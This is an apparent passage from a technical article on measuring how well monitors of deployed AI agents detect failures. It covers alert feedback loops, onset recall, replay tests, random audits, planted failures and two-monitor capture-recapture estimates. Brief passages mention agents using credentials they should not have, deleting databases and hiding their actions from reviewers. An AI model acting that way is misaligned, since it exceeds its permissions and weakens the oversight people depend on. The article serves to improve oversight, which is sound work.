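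Ansari and colleagues explain that giving the model a record of who received treatment can make matters worse, because treated patients are often those at high risk, so the model may learn to use the treatment itself as a sign of danger. Their method estimates how many bad outcomes the treatment prevented and adds them back before scoring. It needs a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect, and it covers only one prediction per patient, so a company would need to change it before using it for daily alerts on the same deployment.

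Repairs also change how well yesterday's failure predicts a failure today. If staff fully repair every failure on the day the monitor catches it, a deployment with a recorded failure yesterday has a 0.2% chance of failing today instead of 80%. A monitor trained before the repairs began will raise another alert today, even though the deployment has been repaired. A monitor trained afterwards will learn to ignore yesterday's failure, so it can miss failures that continue over a weekend when nobody is available to make repairs.

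A model's performance scores can stay high after deployment even when its use causes harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the clinic stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients die sooner than they would have with treatment, and the model separates them from the other patients even more clearly than before. A company could make the same mistake by giving up on deployments that its monitor rates as likely to fail again.

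### Both distortions at once

The monitor without memory illustrates how missed and prevented failures combine. In this example, its alerts now arrive early enough for staff to prevent half of the failures it flags, and a prevented failure has no effect on later days. Staff check only flagged deployments, and the company records the rest as quiet.

| | Without any response to alerts | What happens | What the company records |
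|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, failing | 594 | 297 | 297 |
| Flagged, quiet | 495 | 792 | 792 |
| Unflagged, failing | 396 | 396 | 0 |
| Unflagged, quiet | 98,515 | 98,515 | 98,911 |
| Failure rate | 0.99% | 0.69% | 0.30% |
| Precision | 55% | 27% | 27% |
| Recall | 60% | 43% | 100% |

The first column describes how well the monitor recognises danger. In the records, its precision is half the value in that column because staff prevented failures, and its recall is 100% because nobody looked for the failures it missed. The recorded failure rate is less than a third of the original rate, and unrecorded failures account for most of the drop.

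One distortion lowers precision and the other raises recall, so they can cancel out in F1. The monitor's F1 is 0.57 in the first column and 0.43 in the records. If staff prevented 27% of flagged failures instead of half, recorded precision would be 40% and recorded F1 would be 0.57. An engineer comparing that F1 with the score from before deployment would conclude that nothing had changed.

A company can separate the two distortions only if it records more than a 1 or a 0. Staff could mark a flagged day as "failed", "prevented" or "no danger found", and leave unchecked days blank. Some "prevented" labels will be guesses, because staff can't always tell whether a failure would have happened without their repair. The labels would still keep the next monitor from being trained to treat every successful warning as a false alarm.

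### When the loop is harmless or corrects itself

Alerts do not distort the labels when people would discover the failures anyway. If an agent deletes a live database, customers will complain whether or not the monitor raised an alert. The feedback loop is most dangerous for quiet failures, such as when an agent uses credentials it should not have but breaks nothing.

Retraining tends to correct excess alerts. When a harmless command sets off the monitor, staff check it and record a 0, and the next monitor learns to ignore the command. No similar process corrects a missed failure, so repeated retraining tends to make a monitor raise fewer alerts. The loop created by successful prevention can also correct itself, but only after a retrained monitor stops warning about a real danger and the failures return. A later version can then learn from those failures if somebody notices and records them.

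Because failures can persist for several days, staff who confirm one can search the older logs for the day it began and correct the labels in between. This is an easier way to recover some of the misses. The 36% monitor catches 71 of the 198 episodes, but only 20 of them on the first day. Each caught episode has on average 2.6 earlier failing days that the monitor missed, so correcting the labels would add about 180 failing days to the files and raise the recorded failure rate from 0.35% to 0.54%. Recorded recall would fall from 100% to 66%, and recorded onset recall from 100% to 28%. The new labels would also provide the examples of early failing days needed to train the next monitor to detect failures sooner.

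Even these corrected figures are too high, because staff have no reason to search the logs of the other 127 episodes, which last 3.6 days on average and end without an alert.

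## Which tests on recorded data show whether new failures are detected?

Suppose the company checks every deployment daily for 100 days, whether or not the monitor raised an alert. It then knows the outcome of all 100,000 deployment-days and can run any monitor on the records to see which new failures it detects. If staff had checked only flagged deployments, the results would leave out unrecorded failures, which the next section covers. Engineers set the alert threshold using earlier data, keep it fixed, and give the monitor each day's inputs as they were on that day.

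### Score first failures, relapses and continuations separately

The table gives results for an imaginary monitor in a version of the fleet where 178 of the 198 onsets are relapses.

| State of the deployment | Failing days | Recall | Quiet days | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure on record | 20 | 30% | 90,000 | 0.1% |
| Failed before, quiet yesterday | 178 | 90% | 8,812 | 8% |
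| Failing yesterday | 792 | 98% | 198 | 76% |
| All | 990 | 95% | 99,010 | 1.0% |

The monitor detects 95% of all failing days and 84% of all onsets, but it misses 14 of the 20 first failures. The false positive rates help explain the difference. The monitor wrongly flags a quiet deployment about 80 times as often if that deployment has failed before, so it detects many relapses simply because it is more likely to flag any deployment with a past failure.

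Low recall on first failures can mean that the monitor can't distinguish them from normal operation, or that the threshold is too high for deployments with a clean record. The AUC among those deployments shows which explanation is right. If it is 0.9, lowering their threshold would catch more first failures with a reasonable number of false alarms, but if it is 0.5, no threshold will help.

An engineer can also plot AUC after excluding deployments that failed yesterday, then those that failed in the past two days, and so on, as the conflict study did with longer and longer periods of peace. The next table shows the results for the two-group fleet described earlier, in which each of the 50 poor deployments fails on 16% of days and each of the 950 sound ones on 0.2%. It compares a monitor that has learned which deployments are poor but never reads a log with the monitor without memory, which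 reads only today's log.

| Quiet days required | Failing days left | AUC, history only | AUC, log only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 862 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 424 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 183 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

Excluding only yesterday's failures hardly affects the history monitor, so an engineer who stopped there would still think it was the better of the two. The plot should end with a point for deployments with no recorded failures, because in the fleet where ten defective deployments cause every failure, a list of deployments that have already failed would keep an AUC near 1 however many quiet days the engineer required. The plot should also show the number of failures behind each point, because in that fleet it falls from 160 after one quiet day to about six after three.

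### Compare with monitors that never read the log

The copy rule is the simplest baseline, but its onset recall is always zero, so any monitor that sometimes flags a quiet deployment will beat it on that measure. A stricter baseline is a model trained on all the monitor's information about the past, such as old outcomes, alerts and days since the last failure, but without today's log.

The two methods have to raise the same number of false alerts on previously quiet deployments. In the two-group fleet, flagging all the poor deployments every day would catch 78% of onsets, compared with 60% for the monitor without memory, but it would raise about 35 false alerts a day among those deployments instead of five. Flagging poor deployments at random, with only five false alerts a day, would catch 11%.

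*Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses the skill score from earlier with a random detector as the reference. If the history model is the reference instead, the log reader's skill score for onset recall is (0.60 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11) = 0.55, so the log reader catches just over half of the onsets that the history model would miss.

Comparing the monitor with a crude method, such as ranking logs by length, is also useful. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) compared seven published detectors with an untrained neural network and the raw size of the sensor readings. Only one of the seven had a higher ordinary F1 score than both baselines on more than one of the five datasets.

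### Replay the records with the monitor's own alerts

In the tests so far, a monitor that uses lagged labels can receive true outcomes. To find out how it would perform without them, an engineer starts it with an empty history, gives it its day 1 alerts as input on day 2, and repeats this each day through day 100. The first 20 days should not count towards the score, because some failures were already under way when the replay began.

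The replay has to follow the company's routine, so if staff check every alert before the monitor's next run and cancel the false ones, the replay should cancel them too. The table adds this case to the earlier results for the monitor that catches an unflagged failure one day in ten and tends to repeat its own false alerts.

| Input for the next day | Correct alerts per day | False alerts per day | Precision |
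|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 8.1 | 6.5 | 55% |
| Own alert | 3.7 | 27 | 12% |
| Own alert, false ones cancelled | 3.5 | 5.5 | 39% |

Cancelling false alerts stops them from repeating, but it doesn't help the monitor find the failures it has missed. About ten deployments are failing on a typical day, and the monitor flags fewer than four of them in either replay.

Replay is less reliable when an alert would have led to a repair. If staff would have fixed a deployment on the second day of a failure, the record of the third day does not show what would have happened. Onset recall, which counts only the first day of each failure, is more reliable than recall over all failing days because the first day comes before any repair of that failure. However, a thorough repair might have prevented a later relapse that still appears in the record.

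### Keep, erase and reverse the past alert

The next test changes the monitor's input but not the log. For each deployment-day, the engineer scores the case with yesterday's alert as recorded, then removed, then reversed. The table shows the share of cases that three monitors described earlier would flag, assuming yesterday's alert was correct.

| Monitor | Onset, kept | Onset, reversed | Continuation, kept | Continuation, reversed |
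|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy rule | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| No memory | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Combined | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The last column shows how many continuing failures each monitor can detect from the log when the input wrongly reports a quiet day. There are four times as many continuations as onsets, so this estimate is more precise than onset recall. But it will overstate how many onsets are detected if failures leave clearer traces after the first day.

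Reversing yesterday's alert can change the output of a sound monitor a lot. If yesterday's alerts came from the monitor without memory, the chance of failure today, before anyone reads the log, is 44% after an alert and 0.5% after none. The odds differ by a factor of about 150, so reversing the alert should change the monitor's odds by roughly that much. If they change by a factor of 2,000, the monitor is treating alerts as true outcomes, since the chance of failure today is 80% after a true failure and 0.2% after none. When the log settles the case, reversing the alert should rarely change the decision. Score-injection tests of LLM judges apply the same standard. Language models can also change their answers by chance, so the engineer should first run the unchanged cases twice and measure how often the results differ.

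Erasing the alert is difficult because replacing it with a 0 indicates that there was no alert the day before. A marker for "unknown" avoids this, but only if the monitor's training data included that marker. Another common method replaces each case's alert with one taken at random from a different case.

*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that shuffling one input makes a model predict for input combinations it never learned, so its response may reveal little about how it normally uses that input. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeats the warning and proposes restricted shuffles that stay closer to real data.

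The objection is weak for a single day's outcome in the running example. An input of 0 with a failing log occurs at 198 onsets, and an input of 1 with a quiet log occurs after 198 recoveries, so training on similar records gives a monitor examples of both. The objection is much stronger for a 30-day history. Reversing every day of a clean record produces the record of a deployment that has failed for a month but has no incident notes, and the monitor's training data probably contains nothing like it. An engineer can reduce the problem by using a whole history, with its notes, from another deployment that does similar work.

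Retraining the monitor without past outcomes and alerts gives a fuller answer. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* makes the general point in its subtitle, which states that measuring importance requires "at least One More Model". Both versions should have the same training data and tuning, and the engineer should compare their onset recall at the same false positive rate. If the version without history catches more new failures, the original monitor was relying on history at the expense of evidence in the logs. If it catches as many new failures but fewer continuations, the history helps the monitor track known failures without making it worse at detecting new ones.

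Retraining and reversal can give different results. If a monitor relies heavily on yesterday's alert but the log contains the same information, reversal changes its decisions, while retraining without the alert does not worsen its performance. History can also remain in the other inputs, as when the drone's controller copied its measured speed after its designers withheld the last command. An engineer can check for this by testing whether the remaining inputs distinguish onsets from continuations among deployments that are failing today. If they do, they may contain information about the past, although the later days of a failure may also just look different from the first.

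### A stock-price study that forecasts only new episodes

Singh (2026), in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, takes several of these precautions in forecasting when a detector will begin to fire. The detector is a statistical test that flags a share price when it has recently accelerated too much to fit a random walk. Every trading day, Singh's models rank the unflagged shares by the chance that a flagged episode will begin within 5, 10 or 20 trading days. The data cover 350 US shares from 2004 to 2011 and contain 1,285 episodes.

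Singh excludes shares already in an episode, so that recognising a continuing episode does not count as success. He also withholds the detector's output, because a model could use it to reconstruct the detector instead of learning what happens before an episode. The model's inputs are 17 measures of price and trading volume.

The training and test periods are 140 trading days apart. Singh calculates that the gap must exceed 60 + 20 + 7 = 87 days to ensure that no test input overlaps with the dates used to determine a training label. An input can use the previous 60 days, a label can depend on an onset 20 days ahead, and confirming that onset takes up to seven more days.

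Singh sets each alert threshold on separate validation data to keep false alerts within a set limit, then applies it unchanged to the test data. The table gives results at a 10-day horizon for a model trained on a small sample with extra examples of onsets.

| Target, false alerts per share per year | Actual false alerts | Episodes caught | Median lead in trading days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 11.5% | 5.4 |
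| 1 | 1.03 | 24.1% | 5.9 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 42.5% | 6.5 |

An alert counts as correct if it comes at any time in the ten trading days before an onset. Random alerts at a rate of 1.64 a year would precede about 6% of onsets, or somewhat more if each lasted several days. The model's 42.5% is much better than that, but its alerts are usually wrong. In about 850 share-years of test data, it caught about 60 of roughly 150 onsets and raised some 1,400 false alerts.

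The study chooses which shares to include using information a live user would not have, a flaw Singh acknowledges. He defines episodes by merging flagged runs separated by two days or fewer, then discarding any that last less than five days. Whether a share is in an episode is therefore known only afterwards, while a live user would have only the raw flag. Singh estimates that this affects at least 1,573 of 705,061 share-days, which is 5.7% of the days with a raw flag, and says the direction of the effect is unclear. His first correction would be to exclude shares with a raw flag instead. A company would make the same mistake if it tested its monitor only on deployments that a later investigation had found to be healthy.

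The study also lacks some of the comparisons above, including a model given only the detector's past output, so it can't show how much the price data add to what a user of the detector already knows. At the 10-day horizon, the model trained on all the data had an average AUC of 0.62 over five test periods, but that average includes one period in which its AUC was 0.14, meaning it ranked shares almost backwards. Ranking shares by their price change over 60 days gave a slightly higher average, 0.64.

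### One hit can earn credit for a whole episode

Since one alert may be enough for staff to act, engineers often score monitors by episode instead of by day. A widespread method, *point adjustment*, counts every time step of an episode as detected if the monitor flagged at least one of them, but doesn't change the count of false alarms. A random alert can therefore add hundreds of hits if it falls in a long episode, but only one false alarm if it falls elsewhere.

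Kim and colleagues gave each time step a random score to show how much adjustment can raise F1. On data from a water-treatment testbed, the random scores had an F1 of 0.216 before adjustment and 0.969 after it. The best of the seven published detectors had an adjusted F1 of 0.935. The effect was weaker on server data with shorter episodes, averaging 90 steps, but the random scores still had an adjusted F1 of 0.804.

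In the running example, episodes last five days on average, so random daily alerts can reach an adjusted F1 of only about 0.11. If the company scores the same failures minute by minute, a monitor that flags one random minute in a thousand has an adjusted F1 of 0.945, although it raises 1,440 meaningless alerts a day. Even with daily data, adjustment raises the copy rule's F1 from 0.80 to 0.89 because the rule flags every episode that lasts at least two days, but its onset recall remains zero.

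Kim and colleagues propose applying point adjustment to an episode only if the detector flagged more than a chosen percentage of its steps. Other researchers limit how late an alert can come. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) counts an episode as detected only if an alert comes within five steps of its onset. *Contextual and Seasonal LSTMs for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) still uses point adjustment, alongside a version with a delay limit that ranges from 3 to 150 steps depending on the dataset. *Domain-Prior-Regularized Graph Modeling for Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) rejects any such adjustment and scores each step separately.

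TSB-AD, a widely used benchmark, reports nine scores. The main one, VUS-PR, is based on precision and recall and gives partial credit for alerts close to an episode. Point-adjusted F1 is still among the nine, according to *Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026). *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) describes another of them, which combines the share of episodes detected with precision over single time steps. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends a composite score for cases where one warning during the episode is enough.

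That composite score penalizes random alerts. The minute-by-minute monitor would score about 0.02, because only 1% of its alerts fall within a failure. But the copy rule would score 0.80, because it flags 80% of episodes and 80% of its alerts are correct. A five-day limit on delay would not lower that score, because the rule is only one day late. The score would drop to zero only if the limit required an alert on the first day.

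In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested 11 of the newer metrics with detectors that had no skill. In a single run, these detectors seldom scored close to the best real ones. Lyu also shifted the correct answers in time to see how late they could be and still score well on each metric. Even the strictest metrics gave near-top scores for a shift of half the typical anomaly's length. In the running example, the copy rule's alerts are a day late, which is a quarter of the median episode's length, so most of these metrics would probably give it high scores too.

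Average delay can also hide missed episodes. *FirstDiff* (2026) averages the time from each anomaly's start to its first correct detection, but a missed episode has no detection time. If an engineer leaves out the misses, the copy rule has an average delay of one day, which looks excellent. It is safer to report the share of all episodes flagged by the end of the first, second and third days, both with true outcomes and in the replay.

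Daily scores also can't show whether an alert came before the damage. To test this, an engineer can cut off the first failing day's log just before the harmful action, as *PreAct-Bench* does, and run the monitor on the earlier part.

### How precise is onset recall?

If another monitor catches 14 of the 20 first failures, its measured recall is 70%. The *Wilson interval* gives a range of plausible values for the true recall and works better than the usual plus-or-minus formula when there are few cases. For *k* failures caught out of *n*, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

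[*k* + *z*²/2 ± *z* √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4)] / (*n* + *z*²).

With *k* = 14 and *n* = 20, this gives 48% to 85%. Narrowing the range to about five percentage points either side would take around 320 first failures, or more than four years of records at 20 per 100 days. If the monitor had caught all 20, the usual formula would give an interval of zero width at 100%, while the Wilson interval would run from 84% to 100%.

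Two monitors tested on the same failures need a paired comparison. Suppose the first catches five failures that the second misses, and the second catches one that the first misses. If the monitors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 22% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the first monitor is better.

Testing many versions of a monitor makes a lucky result more likely. If ten monitors each have a 50% chance of catching any new failure, and their errors are independent, there is a 45% chance that at least one catches 14 or more of the 20. Lyu found the same problem with published metrics. When he reported only the best of 41 runs without skill, its score on some AUC-based metrics was at least 90% of the best real detector's on about 60% of the series. He recommends disclosing the number of attempts. A company should also choose a version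 on one set of failures and report its recall on another.

The formula assumes that failures are independent, which they often aren't. In the fleet with ten defective deployments, suppose the monitor catches every relapse in six of them and none in the other four. Treating the 160 onsets as independent gives an interval of 52% to 67%, but treating the ten deployments as independent gives 31% to 83%.

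An engineer can allow for this by drawing deployments at random with replacement, keeping all the days of each one together, and recalculating onset recall. The middle 95% of the results from many such draws gives an interval. Drawing individual days instead would split episodes and treat the parts as separate evidence. Singh likewise keeps the whole price history of each share together. If a faulty update or a joint attack hits many deployments at once, the engineer should draw whole incidents rather than deployments. When failures share both deployments and incidents, it is sensible to calculate the interval each way and report the wider one.

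### What different results imply

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| High overall recall, onset recall near zero | The monitor mostly repeats known failures. |
| High recall on relapses, low recall on first failures | It has learned which deployments fail often. |
| Low recall on first failures, but a high AUC among them | The threshold is too high for deployments with a clean record. |
| No more onsets than a history-only model at the same false positive rate | The log adds no detectable information, or there are too few onsets to tell. |
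| Overall recall drops in the replay, onset recall holds | The original score depended on true outcomes that the monitor won't have in live use. |
| False alerts multiply in the replay | The monitor treats its own mistakes as evidence. |
| Reversing the past alert changes decisions on clear logs | It gives history too much weight. |
| Retraining without history finds more onsets at the same false positive rate | History was drawing it away from evidence in the logs. |
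| High episode recall, low first-day recall | It finds failures late, or copies outcomes that somebody else recorded. |
| High recall on first failures, wide interval | The result is promising, but the company needs more failures or more incidents to confirm it. |

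## How can missed failures be counted while the monitor is in use?

The tests on recorded data need outcomes for every deployment, but staff normally check only those that the monitor flags. The records for the monitor that catches 36% of failing days therefore include the 354 it caught and none of the 636 it missed. The records would be the same if those 636 failing days had never happened, so analysing them cannot reveal the misses. To find them, somebody has to check deployments that the monitor did not flag.

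Complaints are a poor substitute because they cover only the failures that users notice and choose to report. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. That share correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

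### Random audits

A *random audit* checks deployments picked at random, each with a known chance of being picked. Suppose staff investigate every alert and also audit ten unflagged deployments a day, giving each one about a 1 in 100 chance of being checked that day. Each failure found in an audit then represents about 100 days of unflagged failure across the deployments. In this method, called *inverse-probability weighting*, each checked case counts as one divided by its chance of being checked.

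| | Deployment-days | Chance of a check | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 354 | 1 | 354 | 1 | 354 |
| Unflagged | 99,646 | 0.01 | 6 | 100 | 600 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 360 | | 954 |

The estimated recall is 354/954, or 37%, and the true figure is 36%. Without the weights it would be 354/360, or 98%.

The estimated total is unbiased, meaning that it would average 990 over many repeated draws. The recall estimate is slightly biased because the estimated total is in its denominator, as *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) points out for document searches. Here the recall estimate would average about 38%. Random variation between draws matters much more than this bias. With six failures found, the 95% interval for missed failing days is about 220 to 1,300, and the interval for recall is 21% to 62%.

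The company also has to keep audit findings separate from the monitor's own catches. If an audited failure enters the monitor's history, the monitor will flag the same deployment until the failure ends. Six such findings could add about 24 correct alerts for failures that the auditors discovered.

### How many audits are enough?

The 636 missed failing days are 0.64% of the unflagged days, so the probability that *n* random audits find at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 0.0064)^*n*. For 500 audits, or five a day, this is about 96%.

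New failures take more audits to find. The monitor misses 178 of the 198 onsets, and the days on which those 178 occur make up 0.18% of the unflagged days. If only an audit of the onset day counts, the company needs about 1,700 audits for a 95% chance of finding a missed onset.

Staff can avoid most of that extra work by searching earlier logs whenever an audit finds a failure. If this monitor missed any day of an episode, it also missed the first day, so the same 500 audits will probably lead to a missed onset. Long episodes are more likely to turn up in an audit, so staff need to adjust for the number of missed days when they estimate the number of missed onsets. If an episode has four missed days, a finding on any one of them should count as a quarter of an episode, or 25 missed onsets after weighting. This requires logs that cover the whole episode, but it takes only about half as many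 audits as counting onset days alone to reach the same precision.

Sometimes the audits find nothing. To see what that proves, let *p* be the true failure rate among unflagged days, and find the value of *p* at which *n* clean audits would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Therefore, if *n* audits find no failures, the rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

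After 500 clean audits, the upper bound is 0.6%, which still allows almost 600 missed failing days. A monitor with 354 correct alerts could then have a recall of only 37%. To show that recall is at least 90%, the company would have to lower the bound to 39 missed days, which takes about 7,600 clean audits.

Measuring the miss rate also takes more audits than finding one miss. Estimating the 636 missed days to within 20% takes about 13,000 audits, or 130 of the 1,000 deployments each day. Pinterest can label on this scale because a language model does most of the work. It labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each type of violation, enough to detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5%.

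These calculations require independent draws but not independent failures, so they hold even if a single faulty update caused all 636 failing days. They would not hold if staff picked one deployment and audited ten of its days. They also describe only the period that staff audited, not new kinds of failure that may appear the following week.

### Auditing risky deployments more often

Failures are rare among unflagged deployments, but they may be more common in some groups than in others. Suppose a risk score picks out 5,000 of the unflagged days that contain 500 of the 636 missed failures. *Neyman allocation*, which Singh uses to choose training examples, samples each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation within it. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

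| Group | Days | Missed failing days | Rate | Size × standard deviation | Audits out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 5,000 | 500 | 10% | 1,500 | 295 |
| The rest | 94,646 | 136 | 0.14% | 3,585 | 705 |

The company estimates the failures in each group separately and adds the results. The standard error of the total falls from about 250 failing days to 160, so about 410 audits divided this way give as precise an estimate as 1,000 drawn uniformly from all unflagged days.

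In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) tested this idea on 1.7 million news comments, of which 5.9% were toxic. Their keyword filter was almost 95% accurate but removed only 33% of the toxic comments. To estimate how many it had missed, they grouped the remaining comments by a classifier's score and sampled from each group. The best version needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling. A bad classifier would make the estimate less precise but not biased, because people decide whether each sampled comment is toxic. Since the rates in the groups are unknown, Wei and colleagues recommend labelling a few cases in each group first, then using the results to decide how many more to label in each.

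Pinterest uses a risk score more directly, making an item's chance of selection roughly proportional to its views times its score. It adds a small constant to the score so that every item can be drawn. Dobi and colleagues report that this raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation, using the score narrowed the interval by about 46%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the unmodified score. The interval widens because violating items with low scores then enter the sample very rarely, and each one that does has a very large weight.

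The same thing can happen in the fleet. If the company used 950 of its 1,000 audits on the higher-risk group, it would find many failures there but have only a 7% chance of finding any of the other 136 failures. If it did find one, that case would add about 1,900 failing days to the estimate. Those 136 may well be the most important failures to learn about, since both the monitor and the risk score miss them.

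Some audits should give every unflagged deployment the same chance of being selected, regardless of its score or past alerts. A score trained on the monitor's confirmed alerts is likely to miss the same failures as the monitor. A rule that favours deployments with past alerts has a similar defect, because a deployment may have its first failure without ever having had an alert. Equal-chance audits also provide a simple check on the weighted estimate, which depends on the company recording every selection probability correctly.

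### When the auditors are wrong

The example so far assumes that the auditors make no mistakes. Suppose instead that they wrongly report a failure on 1% of quiet days. In about 1,000 audits, they would report ten false failures alongside the six real ones. After weighting, the estimate of missed failing days would rise from 600 to 1,600, and the monitor's estimated recall would fall from 37% to 18%. Real failures that the auditors overlook distort the estimate much less. If the auditors recognise only 90% of real failures, the estimate is 10% too low.

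Dobi and colleagues give the same warning for content that is rarer still. When 0.1% of items break a rule, a false positive rate of just 0.1% makes about half of the reported violations false. They describe a standard correction, named after Rogan and Gladen. If auditors recognise a share *r* of real failures and wrongly report a share *f* of quiet days, then

true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

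With *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 1%, the auditors would report failures on 1.57% of unflagged days, and the formula correctly returns 0.64%. But the company has to know *f* precisely. If it tested the auditors on 1,000 quiet days and they wrongly reported failures on ten of them, the 95% interval for *f* would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from below zero to about 1.2%.

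It is better to check every reported failure again. This takes only 16 extra checks here, and if the second reviewer also has a 1% false positive rate and makes independent mistakes, the ten false failures fall to about 0.1. The second reviewer should not see the first verdict, because language models readily deferred to earlier reviews. Even then, the second check won't catch the error if both reviewers misread the same harmless command.

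Rechecking reported failures doesn't find the ones that auditors overlook. Pinterest sends human reviewers a random subsample of all its audited items, including those the language model considered harmless, and uses the results to estimate the model's false positive and false negative rates. The estimate of missed failures will still be too low if an agent has hidden its actions from the human reviewers as well.

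### Withholding alerts at random

Auditing unflagged deployments reveals failures the monitor missed, but not what would have happened if an alert had not changed the outcome. Learning that requires some randomness in the alerts.

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, studied a medical case of this kind. They trained three models on Stanford hospital records to predict the results of common blood tests. When a model was confident, an alert would advise the doctor not to order the test. Each alert a doctor followed would therefore remove a label, whereas an alert in the running example creates one. The remaining labels would come mostly from patients whose results were hard to predict, so the models would look worse than they were. In the simulated deployment, the AUC calculated from these labels was up to 20% too low.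 Corbin and colleagues think this could lead a hospital to abandon a useful tool.

They then withheld each alert with a fixed probability. When they withheld 5% of alerts, each patient whose alert was withheld counted 20 times and each patient who triggered no alert counted once. The weighted AUC matched the true AUC at every alert threshold they tried and at every withholding probability from 99% down to 1%, although the estimates varied more as the probability fell and the weights grew.

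The random draw is important because doctors sometimes ignore alerts. A hospital could instead use the tests that doctors order despite an alert, but doctors may ignore alerts for reasons that are not in the records, which would make the weights wrong. Corbin and colleagues avoid this error by treating every case with a displayed alert as missing, whatever the doctor did. They simulated the method on past records in which no doctor saw an alert, so their result supports the statistics but does not show how the method would work in a hospital.

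An AI company could use the same method to estimate how many failures its repairs prevent. In the earlier example, staff prevented half of the failures that the monitor without memory flagged, which cut its recorded precision from 55% to 27%. If the company withheld 5% of the 1,089 alerts, or 54, from the repair team, about 30 of those deployment-days would end in failure, and the estimated precision would return to 55%. Staff would otherwise have prevented about 15 of those failures. Letting them happen may be acceptable if they only waste computing time, but not if they delete customer files. Auditing an unflagged deployment, by contrast, requires only staff time.

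### Planting failures

A company can also plant failures in test deployments and count how many the monitor flags. It knows when each one starts, so it can measure onset recall directly, without searching thousands of healthy logs. If the monitor flags 120 of 200 planted failures on the first day, the 95% interval for onset recall is about 53% to 67%.

That figure applies only to the kinds of failure the company thought of planting. Suppose these kinds make up 40% of real failures, and the monitor catches 90% of them but only 10% of the others. Its recall is then 90% on planted failures but 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 10% = 42% on real ones.

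*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) is explicit about this limit. In one experiment, the designers simulated data without a language model and wrote the signs of each failure into it. The detector found 71% of the failures. They state that this result measures whether the detector can recover those signs, not whether a real model would produce them, and they base no claim about deployment on it. The simulation was still useful because it included a type of failure missing from their real data.

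People who plant a fault cannot always predict how an agent will react to it. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports an audit in which researchers planted faults in agents' work and classified the agents' responses by fixed rules. One response, "quiet replacement", did not fit the rules at all, yet it made up between 10% and 85% of the cases that could be classified. Planted failures are therefore useful for finding blind spots, and for checking each day that the monitor is still running. The company should keep them out of the outcome records so that it does not train the next monitor on artificial failures.

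### A second monitor

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Two monitors allow a similar calculation. If one confirms *n*₁ failing days, the other confirms *n*₂, and both confirm *m* of the same days, the *Lincoln–Petersen* estimate of the total number of failing days is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. *Context Engineering* (2026) notes that software engineers have used this method to estimate the total number of defects from those found by two independent reviewers.

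Suppose the monitor without memory catches 594 of the 990 failing days and a second monitor catches 495. If they catch failures independently, they will have 297 days in common, and the estimated total is 594 × 495 / 297 = 990, which is correct.

Now suppose that half of 990 failing days leave no trace that either monitor can detect. Of the other 495, one monitor catches 80% and the other 60%, independently, so they catch 396 and 297 days, with about 238 caught by both. The estimate from this overlap is 495 failing days, which omits all the undetectable ones. The better monitor therefore appears to have a recall of 80% when its recall is really 40%.

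Even a modest tendency to miss the same cases causes a noticeable error in the estimate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested whether two detectors of machine-written text make independent mistakes. Their false alarms were independent. On 1.77 million English pages written by people, both wrongly flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. But their misses were correlated, at 0.27 and 0.18 on two collections of machine-written text. If the two failure monitors' misses had a correlation of 0.27, both would catch about 362 of the same failing days instead of 297. The estimated total would be 811, and the first monitor's recall would appear to be 73% instead of 60%.

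The problem is probably worse when both monitors are language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, several times the usual figure for human forecasters. Forecasting errors differ from missed alerts, but if the two monitors' misses were that strongly correlated, the first monitor's recall would appear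 to be 98%.

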